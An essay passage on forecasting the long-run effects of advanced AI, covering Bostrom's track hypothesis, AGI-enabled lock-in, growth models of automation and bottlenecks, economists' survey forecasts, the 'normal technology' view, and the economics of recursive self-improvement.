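In his comment for Hanson's discussion, Bostrom also suggested how people might predict superintelligences' final goals. People will create the first superintelligences, so they should be able to influence their values. Superintelligences would then have enough technology to make the world fit those values. So a forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and work out what kind of world would best satisfy each of them.

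Bostrom called this the *track hypothesis*. Each of these values has its own track, a course of development that leads to a world with as much of that value as possible. Once events are on a track, they follow it to the end. If the dominant value were pleasure, for instance, matter within reach would gradually take whatever form produced the most pleasure.

The hypothesis can still supply a conditional forecast for each set of values, even though nobody knows which values will win. If eight sets of values were equally likely to win, a forecaster would have three bits of uncertainty about the final state, which is very little for a question about the whole future. The hypothesis also gives people a reason to study who is building the technology and what they want, which they can do before the jump.

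The assumption that the list of tracks is short is harder to defend. Bostrom thought a superintelligence would end up with unintended values only if its creators made a serious mistake. If such mistakes are easy to make, the list has to include goals nobody chose, and there could be a vast number of those. People's own values are also vague. Two governments might both say they want human happiness but mean different things by it, and a small difference could produce very different worlds once powerful machines pursued each version to its limit. Agents with different values might also bargain and settle on a mixture that nobody had listed.

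Even a forecaster who knew which value would win might not be able to describe the result. Bostrom admitted, for example, that it could be hard to compute which physical structure contains the most pleasure.

### Outcomes that last

The track hypothesis assumes that whoever is in control stays in control and keeps the same values. Nobody has managed this for long. Rulers die, their heirs want different things, and new inventions or foreign armies disrupt whatever order remains. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general abilities like a person's, could change this. They concluded that institutions run by AGI could, with high probability, pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

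They call a feature of the world *locked in* at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. By this definition, forecasting becomes easier after a lock-in.

The philosopher William MacAskill describes how it might work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose one government dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then gives the AGI control of the police and the army. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. Whenever the working systems learn something new, officials or machines can load an original copy and ask it whether its successors still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton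 to interpret the US Constitution.

He describes other ways an outcome could last. Leaders might live indefinitely, or design the next generation to agree with them. Groups that settled other star systems might keep them permanently if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. Inventions would stop upsetting the existing order if people had already discovered nearly everything there was to discover.

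Skeptics often say that the effects of present events will "wash out" over a long enough time, as nearly everything has so far. MacAskill replies that past change does not prove future change. A ball on a roulette wheel moves wildly but comes to rest in one slot. He also argues that rulers could reach "lock-in escape velocity", turning a short hold on power into a long one. If they secured ten years in office, they might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty.

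Which side is right depends largely on how the risk of losing power changes over time. Suppose a regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first period. If that risk stays constant, the regime has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods. If it halves each period, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Any constant risk, however small, will eventually bring a regime down. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need to keep its yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million. Caplan raised this problem against Hanson's hope that ems would leave their human owners in peace. He noted that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance would be around 40 per cent per human year, because ems live so fast.

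No institution has a record that could support such a number. MacAskill notes that every past advantage for defenders, such as castles, eventually gave way to new weapons. His scheme also depends on people being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they intend. Nobody could be sure that discovery had ended, because some weapons might remain undiscovered.

MacAskill says he is not confident that events with such lasting effects will occur. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, which would narrow the typical spread of outcomes by about 18 per cent. On that estimate, most of the uncertainty about how well things will go in the long run would remain in 2100.

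Lock-in is also less useful for forecasting before it happens than afterward. It may be practically impossible to foresee which power will write the permanent rules, in which case a forecaster could predict only that the winner's rules will last. Even someone who knew the rules could not foresee many of their effects. If James Madison could be consulted today, he would presumably give a definite answer to a question about satellites, but nobody in 1790 could have asked it.

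Forecasts based on competition might also fail in a locked-in world. In Hanson's forecast, wages fall to subsistence because nobody can stop people from making more copies. A government that controlled the whole world could limit copying and set wages. If several powers shared the world under a lasting truce, each might set its own rules, though any that allowed more copying could outgrow the others. A forecast of wages after the jump therefore depends on how likely somebody is to gain the power to end the competition, a probability that cannot be derived from the economics of copying.

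## Economic models of a world where machines do the work

Economists who model an economy where machines do the work usually assume that nobody gains the power to end competition, and that people and companies go on buying, selling and investing much as they do now. With those assumptions, they can ask how fast output would grow and how much people would earn for their work.

These models start from a difference between machines and workers. A company can spend its profits on more machines, whose output pays for still more machines. It can also hire workers away from other companies, but the total number of workers depends on how many children people had decades ago. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, treat this difference as the main reason to expect more from AI than from earlier inventions. Electricity made workers more productive, but a machine that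 can replace a worker would let companies buy more labour with their profits.

### A small change in an exponent

Suppose that output x starts at 1 and grows according to

dx/dt = g x^(1+e),

where g is 3 per cent a year. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, g xᵉ. If e is zero, the economy grows at 3 per cent for ever. If e is negative, growth slows as the economy gets bigger, and if e is positive, growth speeds up. For any e other than zero, the solution is

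x(t) = (1 − e g t)^(−1/e).

When e is positive, the bracket reaches zero after 1/(e g) years, and output becomes infinite. With e = 0.5, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. (Kremer's model of population has the same form, with e = 1.)

| e | Output after 20 years | Output after 60 years | Growth rate in year 60 | Output becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 1.6% | never |
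| 0 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 3% | never |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 7.3 | 3.7% | after 333 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 100 | 30% | after 67 years |

After 20 years, the four economies are still so similar that a recession or a war could hide the differences between them. After 60 years, one is nearly thirty times as large as another. A forecaster therefore needs to know e quite accurately, but a few decades of output data may not be enough to determine even whether e is positive.

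Growth theory offers another way to find its sign. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = AKᵝ, where K is the stock of machines and other capital and A is productivity, which rises as people discover better methods. Doubling K multiplies output by 2ᵝ. Research also has diminishing returns, because good ideas get harder to find. From an estimate for the American economy, they calculate that productivity eventually rises with research effort to the power 0.32, so doubling the effort raises productivity by about 25 per cent. Output pays for both machines and research, and growth accelerates if the two exponents add up to more than one:

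β + 0.32 > 1.

While the number of workers is fixed, β is roughly 0.3, because extra machines are of limited use without people to run them. The sum is then about 0.62, and reinvestment alone cannot sustain growth. If machines can do all the work, doubling them also doubles the whole workforce, so β should be close to 1 and the sum close to 1.32. Even a β of 0.7 would be enough for reinvestment alone to sustain growth.

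This argument is fairly robust to errors in β, but less so to changes in the 0.32 figure, which comes from a period when people did the research. The Lucas critique gives a reason to doubt that the figure would stay the same when machines do the research, though it could rise or fall.

### What stops the curve

Any growth curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, like the Doomsday equation, must fail before that date. The important question is how much growth comes first. Economists often call growth *explosive* if it exceeds 30 per cent a year, as *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) does.

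Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that limits on land and energy leave room for a period of explosive growth. Towns and buildings cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if output required a proportional amount of built-up land, it could rise about 67-fold, which would take 16 years at 30 per cent a year. People also use roughly a thousandth as much energy as reaches the Earth from the Sun.

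But these limits leave less room for explosive growth if growth accelerates gradually. In the table, the economy with e = 0.5 reaches 30 per cent growth only after its output has risen a hundredfold, and it would run out of land before then. With e = 1 it would reach 30 per cent after a tenfold rise, well within the limit. So a distant limit can rule out explosive growth if e is small, unless automation also raises g.

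People can also learn to use less land and energy for each unit of output. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, finds that the energy needed for a calculation fell by a factor of about ten trillion between the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and a modern desktop machine. But computing is an unusually favourable case, and nobody expects a similar fall in the energy needed to melt a tonne of steel.

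Factories also take time to build. China's economy grew about 10 per cent a year for a long period and about 15 per cent in its best years, so explosive growth would require twice that best rate. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is feasible if AI helps with the building. They also make a rougher estimate from history. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slowing of population growth. This gives them a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold, though they lower the figure after looking at particular resources. The estimate is weak evidence because it is based on a single past event.

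Growth could become explosive even without new ideas if machine workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware for one machine worker would cost about $15,000, based on one guess that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. In their model, an economy that invests at least 20 per cent of its output would then grow by more than 30 per cent a year. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the hardware would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. They expect the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, so a tenfold underestimate would delay the explosive growth by about eight years.

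### Why unlimited machine work may only double output

These calculations assume that machines can do nearly everything. If they can do only some kinds of work, the work left to people may limit how much the whole economy can produce. A restaurant with unlimited free cooked meals but only one waiter will not serve many more customers.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily people can replace one kind of work with another. At zero they need the two in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, a large enough supply of either kind can make up for the lack of the other. Suppose an economy needs two equally important kinds of task, in amounts a and b, and the elasticity is 0.5. The standard formula then becomes

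Y = 2 / (1/a + 1/b).

In a model where a and b are the amounts of two kinds of work and output is 2/(1/a + 1/b), output is 1 when a and b are both 1. If machines raise a to 10 while b stays at 1, output rises to 1.82, and if they raise a to 100, it rises to 1.98. As a grows without limit, 1/a approaches zero and output approaches 2, so unlimited free work of one kind only doubles output.

The people who used to do the automated tasks can move to the other tasks. If they are equally good at those, b rises to 2 and output to 4. But the limit disappears only when machines can do the second kind of task too. If a and b both rise to 100, so does output.

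The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. If half of all tasks are automated and nobody changes jobs, the formula gives a maximum output of 1.8 times the original at an elasticity of 0.45 and about 100 times at 0.87. A forecaster who accepts the whole range can therefore rule out very little. It is also unclear whether the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole is the right one to use between tasks that machines can do and tasks that they cannot.

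Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If the fraction is 5 per cent, machines do 92 per cent of all tasks after 50 years and more than 99 per cent after 100. Growth in their model still settles at a steady rate rather than exploding. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on each one, while the few tasks left to people stay expensive. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer user now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times more productive.

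Weak links also affect when growth arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if machines take over tasks at a constant rate until none are left, growth is slow at first and very fast at the end, because the last tasks limit total output until machines can do them too. If growth is modest after machines have taken over 80 per cent of tasks, observers cannot conclude that it will stay modest as machines take over the rest.

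### Wages before and after the last task

How well work pays depends on whether it is still a bottleneck. In the two-task economy, suppose employers pay for each kind of work what one more unit adds to output. The wage for the second kind is then 2/(1 + b/a)², which is 0.5 when a and b are both 1. As machines make the first kind of work unlimited, this wage rises toward 2, four times as much. Workers doing the second kind then receive nearly all of the economy's income, because the automated work is almost free.

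In the example from Aghion and colleagues, capital's share of income rises from zero to about a third as automation continues. Labour keeps about two thirds however few tasks it has left, as long as there are always some. If machines can do every task, wages fall with the price of machines, as they do in Hanson's economy of copied minds.

Forecasters can't tell from rapid growth in output alone whether wages will rise or fall. Nordhaus simulated an economy in which capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year and substitutes for labour with an elasticity of 1.25. Capital eventually receives almost all the income, but total income grows so quickly that wages are rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 model by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity can grow by more than 18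 per cent a year while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income. In Nordhaus's simulation, people remain useful as machines multiply because the two are only partial substitutes. Before choosing a model, an economist has to judge whether that would still be true of machines that can do everything a person does.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus also looked for signs that an economic singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year, was already approaching. In his model, this can happen only if information technology substitutes easily for labour and other inputs, with an elasticity of substitution above one. Income would then shift towards the owners of information technology, which improves quickly, and growth would keep rising. He derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

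| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (elasticity above 1) | The elasticity is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
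| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology becomes a larger share of capital | It did, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden improvements in technology show up as faster productivity growth in other industries | They did not, in most industries | Negative |

For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the trends in a straight line. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80 per cent, which would happen around 2100 at the recent rate of increase. He concluded that a singularity was not near. He published the paper in a journal in 2021.

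The tests are useful because they specify what to watch, and anyone can repeat them with new data. The results are good evidence that no singularity was under way in 2015, but weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because a straight-line projection of an accelerating process gives a date that is too late.

The elasticity may also change. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* reports that most estimates for capital and labour are well below one, which by Nordhaus's reasoning would rule out a singularity. But those estimates describe how easily companies replaced workers with past machines, such as lorries and lathes, which needed human operators. Erdil and Besiroglu get explosive growth with an elasticity below one by letting machines take over more tasks over time. They therefore disagree with Nordhaus less about economics than they seem to, since he models growth in the number of machines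 and they also model machines becoming able to do new things.

### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists and others about three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, though laws and habits might still delay its use. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14 per cent. Participants then forecast average annual growth in the American economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. The table gives median forecasts for 2045–2049. *Superforecasters* are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

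| Group | Growth expected overall | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Median 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

Even the AI experts' median forecast is far below 30 per cent. The economists' forecasts imply that rapid progress in AI would make the economy of 2050 about 25 per cent larger than they expect overall. In the formula with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited machine work in a fifth of all tasks would have the same effect, even if nobody changed jobs. The comparison is rough because the economists' overall forecasts already allow for some progress in AI, but it suggests that the median economist expects people to use only a small part of the machines' ability by 2050, or expects very severe bottlenecks.

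Their written explanations fit this. They most often mentioned how long earlier technologies, such as electricity and the personal computer, took to raise productivity, but also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Herbert Simon expressed similar beliefs in 1965, when he wrote that computers would be able to do anything a man could do but would not greatly speed up productivity growth. Nordhaus thinks that computers with that ability probably would speed it up greatly.

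The economists' forecasts also varied considerably around the median. When Karger and colleagues combined the full probability distributions for the rapid scenario, they found a one in ten chance of growth above 8.4 per cent in 2045–2049. Most of the disagreement about the long run remained after participants had assumed the same level of AI, which is evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about whether powerful AI will arrive. News about AI's abilities will therefore not resolve this disagreement.

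The sample was small. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, and the researchers kept the answers of 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The economists were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results little.

Erdil and Besiroglu, by contrast, put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50 per cent if AI can do most or all human work. The estimates differ partly because Erdil and Besiroglu count a single year of 30 per cent growth in the world economy before 2100 as explosive growth, while the survey asked about five-year averages in one country by 2049. Someone who expected machines to take over the last tasks in the 2070s could agree with both estimates.

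### What GDP would miss

All these forecasts are about national or world gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services an economy produces. If a family would have paid a solicitor £500 for a will, and a free AI system writes one just as good, the family is £500 better off but the fee disappears from GDP. Statisticians could record this as a fall in the price of wills, but only if they treated the free version as the same product.

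Such gaps have been small so far. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5 per cent. They think statistical errors are unlikely to hide explosive growth, partly because statistical agencies in a richer economy would have more money and better tools. That seems reasonable for an error that everyone can anticipate, but the estimate covers a period when free services replaced little of what people paid for.

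A second problem is that GDP, even if measured perfectly, can miss large changes in what machines can do. In the two-task economy, machines can do a million times more of the first kind of work while output less than doubles. GDP is accurate here, since people are only about twice as well off, but it would be of little use to a general assessing what the machines could do in a war or an engineer planning the electricity supply. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that energy use, chip production or military strength could grow explosively while GDP did not. A forecast of 3.5 per cent GDP growth could therefore be correct even if the world had become unfamiliar, so forecasters should choose the quantity that matters for the decision at hand.

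### The assumptions that stay fixed

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a more general objection in February 2026. He argued that economists who write about a world with human-level AI change the numbers in their models but leave the structure alone. A model reduces the world to perhaps ten quantities and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, so nearly everything depends on what the economist chose to leave out, and the usual choices come from an economy of human beings. He gave several examples:

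- Ownership. Models assume secure property, but property depends on a state that is able and willing to enforce it, which powerful AI might change.
- Preferences. Economists usually take what people want as given. If AI systems understand people as well as parents understand a five-year-old, they may be able to change what people want.
- Firms and competitors. Models count separate companies and workers, but AI systems may copy themselves, merge or split.
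- Consumers. Models assume that only people consume. An AI system that owned property might spend money on aims of its own.

He also criticised the argument that people will always find paid work through *comparative advantage*, the principle that even a less able worker can gain from trade because the more able worker's time is limited. A machine worker's time is hardly limited if anyone can run another copy for a few pence an hour. People could still trade with machines, but their wages might not buy food.

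Kulveit illustrated the danger with a forecast that depends on ten assumptions, each 60 per cent likely to be right. The chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This overstates the problem, because the assumptions may be correlated, in which case the chance could be as high as 60 per cent, and because a false assumption need not reverse the conclusion. For example, if machines own property and spend their income, total output may still grow explosively. Erdil and Besiroglu had already considered that case and thought it would weaken one bottleneck, because machines might not share people's preference for human-produced goods and services.

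One reader made a similar reply to Kulveit. He accepted that a rigorous model can mislead, but he wanted to see a conclusion that fails once AI systems are consumers or can influence preferences. He didn't think that forecasts of explosive growth or of a falling share of income for workers would fail in this way. Kulveit answered with an estimate by the Nobel prize-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, which Karger and colleagues summarise as an addition of about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and an essay by the economist Philip Trammell on who will own capital in the next century. He judged that the unstated assumptions behind the estimate had about a one in a thousand chance of holding, and those behind the essay about one in a hundred.

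The objection is strongest against forecasts of who will be rich and what they will be free to do, since these depend directly on ownership and power. It is weaker against forecasts of total output, which require only that somebody keeps investing. Kulveit did not object to narrow models with a clearly stated scope. An economist who largely agreed with him wrote that more ambitious models are rare because reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so papers that make small changes to accepted models are much easier to publish.

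Another reader added market power to the list, because most growth models assume that many companies compete, while AI might concentrate production in a few, especially hardware makers. This could change the wage forecast. If competing companies sell a machine worker for the $15,000 it costs to make, human workers have to compete with that price. A single company that controlled the supply of chips might charge $60,000, and people could then ask for higher pay.

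## The view that change will stay gradual enough to forecast

All these models describe an economy that machines have already transformed. Some people expect the change to take decades, so they think forecasters can leave that economy until later and correct early mistakes along the way. Max More summed up this view in his 1998 comment on Vinge: "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity."

One of the two steps More doubted in Vinge's argument is the step from machines of human ability to machines far beyond it. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence but have not managed to raise human intelligence with it, and he saw no reason why machines should do better. The comparison is a little unfair, because an AI developer can edit a program, test a thousand versions and keep the best one, which a scientist can't do with a colleague's brain.

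More's doubts about the other step, from superintelligence to a transformed world, are harder to answer. He expected the effects of a superintelligence to be continuous even if it arrived suddenly, because it would still need money and the help of slower minds. He gave the example of computers, which businesses used for decades before they saw clear gains in productivity. Those gains came as businesses reorganised their work around the machines.

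### From invention to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar case in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" and restate it in their newsletter of the same name. They argue that AI helps or harms people when it is put to use, and that several slow steps separate invention from use. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan illustrates these steps with software. Researchers invent a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users make simple apps with it, and eventually people and institutions adapt.

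Each step has its own speed limit. Users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, whereas institutions may put off a reform for decades. Air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it. Even a small inconvenience can delay adoption. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

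Narayanan and Kapoor expect such delays to persist even if AI systems learn to improve their own design, because people would still have to change laws and reorganise hospitals. They found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 won them new readers. They had predicted that AI's effects would be slow, not that its technical progress would be, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view.

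They think technical progress is more predictable than its social effects. AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, and the election manipulation that many people expected has not happened. They wrote that nobody knew what AI's social effects would be in three to five years, even if people used only the abilities AI already had. They also accept a limit on how far ahead people can forecast. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they say, people could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Their argument therefore gives much more support to forecasts of how fast AI will change society than to forecasts of what the changes will be.

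Gradual change can also add up to a break with the past. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The Industrial Revolution took more than a century. A forecaster who revised his predictions every year would have done well throughout, but a London merchant in 1750 could not have described what life would be like in 1900.

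### How much growth a singularity would need

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He doubts that they would then make themselves hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. If intelligence grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Advocates of the singularity hypothesis therefore usually assume faster growth. In one model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

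Thorstad thinks such claims need unusually strong evidence. Besides bottlenecks and physical limits, he points out that good ideas become harder to find, much as fish become harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. Each billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip between 1971 and 2014, but they needed far more people and money to do it because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it would remain if machines replaced human researchers.

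Thorstad finds little to outweigh this. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, citing the difference between what Alan Turing could design and what an average person could. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the first years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer.

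Another of Thorstad's arguments depends on the choice of scale. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in chess and Go ratings. But by the Elo formula, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds. Nobody has shown whether ratings or odds are the right measure of intelligence.

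Thorstad makes a good case against machine ability rising by several orders of magnitude within months. But the conditions forecasters rely on could end with a much smaller change, such as the arrival of machines with ordinary human ability, which he is willing to grant.

### Henry Adams and the year 2025

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree more about history than about the technology. The expectation that technology will bring such a transformation is older than computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for all technology. He later extended it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

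A participant in the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea suggested that people keep making this mistake because they pay most attention to whatever is growing fastest, which is often about to peak. They plotted population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then expansion into space, and by 1998 they were plotting computer memory and speed. He illustrated the mistake by describing how he and his son once calculated when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

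Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. The forecaster Theodore Modis holds that growth under competition follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use in the United States and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. The figure is now around 92 per cent. Early data are a poor guide to where such a curve will level off, because at a tenth of its final height it is still growing at 90 per cent of its original rate. The inventor Ray Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but expects a new curve to take over each time one levels off, so that progress as a whole stays exponential.

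Past upheavals might show whether society can absorb such changes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven, including writing, the Black Death, nuclear weapons and the internet, and concludes that none was a true singularity, because new institutions eventually brought each under control. This is reassuring about the very long run, but societies can collapse before those institutions take hold. The list also includes the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyage of 1492. States and markets did eventually absorb it, but within a few generations much of the population of the Americas had died and the largest empires there had fallen.

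Fisher and Severini frame the dispute as a question of whether innovations or the obstacles to further innovation grow faster. Progress stagnates if obstacles grow faster, stays steady if both grow at the same rate, and accelerates if innovations grow faster. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so research effort must double in that time to keep progress steady. So far, the extra effort has come from training more researchers, but AI may soon supply much of it.

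### AI that improves AI

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI self-improvement could speed up without any further growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that such machines would not necessarily cause one, because each improvement may make the next one harder.

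They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Their calculation goes round a loop:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so 1 per cent more effort eventually gives about 1 per cent more efficiency. (Efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.)
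2. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, which is about 15 per cent for each full point.

Cunningham and colleagues use the speed gains that AI engineers report to estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent a point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, the loop returns roughly 0.6 per cent for every 1 per cent put in, which is too little for the loop to sustain itself. But they think it is getting stronger. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and workers in a later survey at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, put the figure at about four. These are people's own estimates, and the two groups are not strictly comparable.

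The result is also sensitive to the first step, in which Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. They also cite an estimate of tenfold growth for the whole process of building a model. If that estimate were right and the other figures stayed the same, 1 per cent more effort would give about 2.1 per cent more efficiency. The threshold would fall to about 7 per cent a point, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on running AI systems for research, on which Cunningham and colleagues found no data.

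Even a self-sustaining loop might not continue for long, because AI may be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If code already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity, for example, using the chip more fully can at most double the code's speed. The growth spurt would end when the parts AI had improved less became the bottleneck. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at nursing or management. Progress inside the laboratories could then accelerate while the rest of the economy stayed almost unchanged, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

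Others expect the feedback to matter soon. In September 2026, the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

### Fast capabilities and slow adoption

According to Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and rose about half as fast before April 2024. A forecaster who extended the older trend from that date would have been about seven points too low a year later, roughly what a tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds. That is a considerable error, but the forecaster would have noticed it from new scores within months.

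American firms have taken up AI more slowly. On the same Census Bureau question, the share using it rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

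Adoption at this pace would leave time to correct a forecast. If the share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, half of firms will use AI by early 2031. If it keeps growing by the same proportion, about 35 per cent a year, half will use it by spring 2029. The two forecasts for July 2027 are 28 and 30 per cent, a gap a survey could easily miss, but for July 2028 they are 34 and 40 per cent. A forecaster would probably know which was closer before half of firms had adopted AI.

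However, these figures measure the share of firms that use AI, so a firm that occasionally drafts an advertisement with a chatbot counts as much as one that has handed its accounts to AI agents. Firms could start using AI much more extensively while that share hardly changed.

### When steady progress has a sudden effect

Social effects can be abrupt even when capability rises smoothly, because many effects begin only when something crosses a threshold. Suppose a machine can do a job as well as a person, and its cost halves every year. An employer switches when the machine becomes cheaper than the wage. If wages for the job range from £10 to £40 an hour, the last employer switches two years after the first. If wages all lie between £20 and £22, the same rate of decline in the machine's cost leads every employer to switch within about seven weeks.

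In practice, contracts, laws and habits would stretch those seven weeks, perhaps by years. Occupations would also reach their thresholds at different times, so total employment might change smoothly even if each occupation changed suddenly. A finance minister could then forecast tax revenue quite well even if translators had little warning of the change in their own work.

Long tasks create another threshold. Suppose a machine must get all 100 steps of a job right, and its error rate per step halves each year.

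| Year | Errors per step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 28% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 53% |
| 4 | 0.31% | 73% |

A company that needs the machine to succeed at least half the time will find it useless for the first two years and useful in the third, even though the machine improved at a constant rate. Thorstad accepts that AI models sometimes gain abilities suddenly, but says nobody has shown how such leaps would add up to a singularity. Sudden leaps could still make a forecast about a particular industry wrong.

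Feedback also has a threshold. If each gain leads to another 0.6 times as large, an initial gain of 1 per cent adds 0.6 per cent, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. The total is 1/(1 − s), where s is the share returned each round. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the total from 2.5 to 3.3 per cent, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5 to 10 per cent. When s reaches 1, the total grows without limit. So if the loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe keeps strengthening at a steady rate, most of the effect will come as s approaches 1. Each round takes time, though, which could spread even a large effect over several years.

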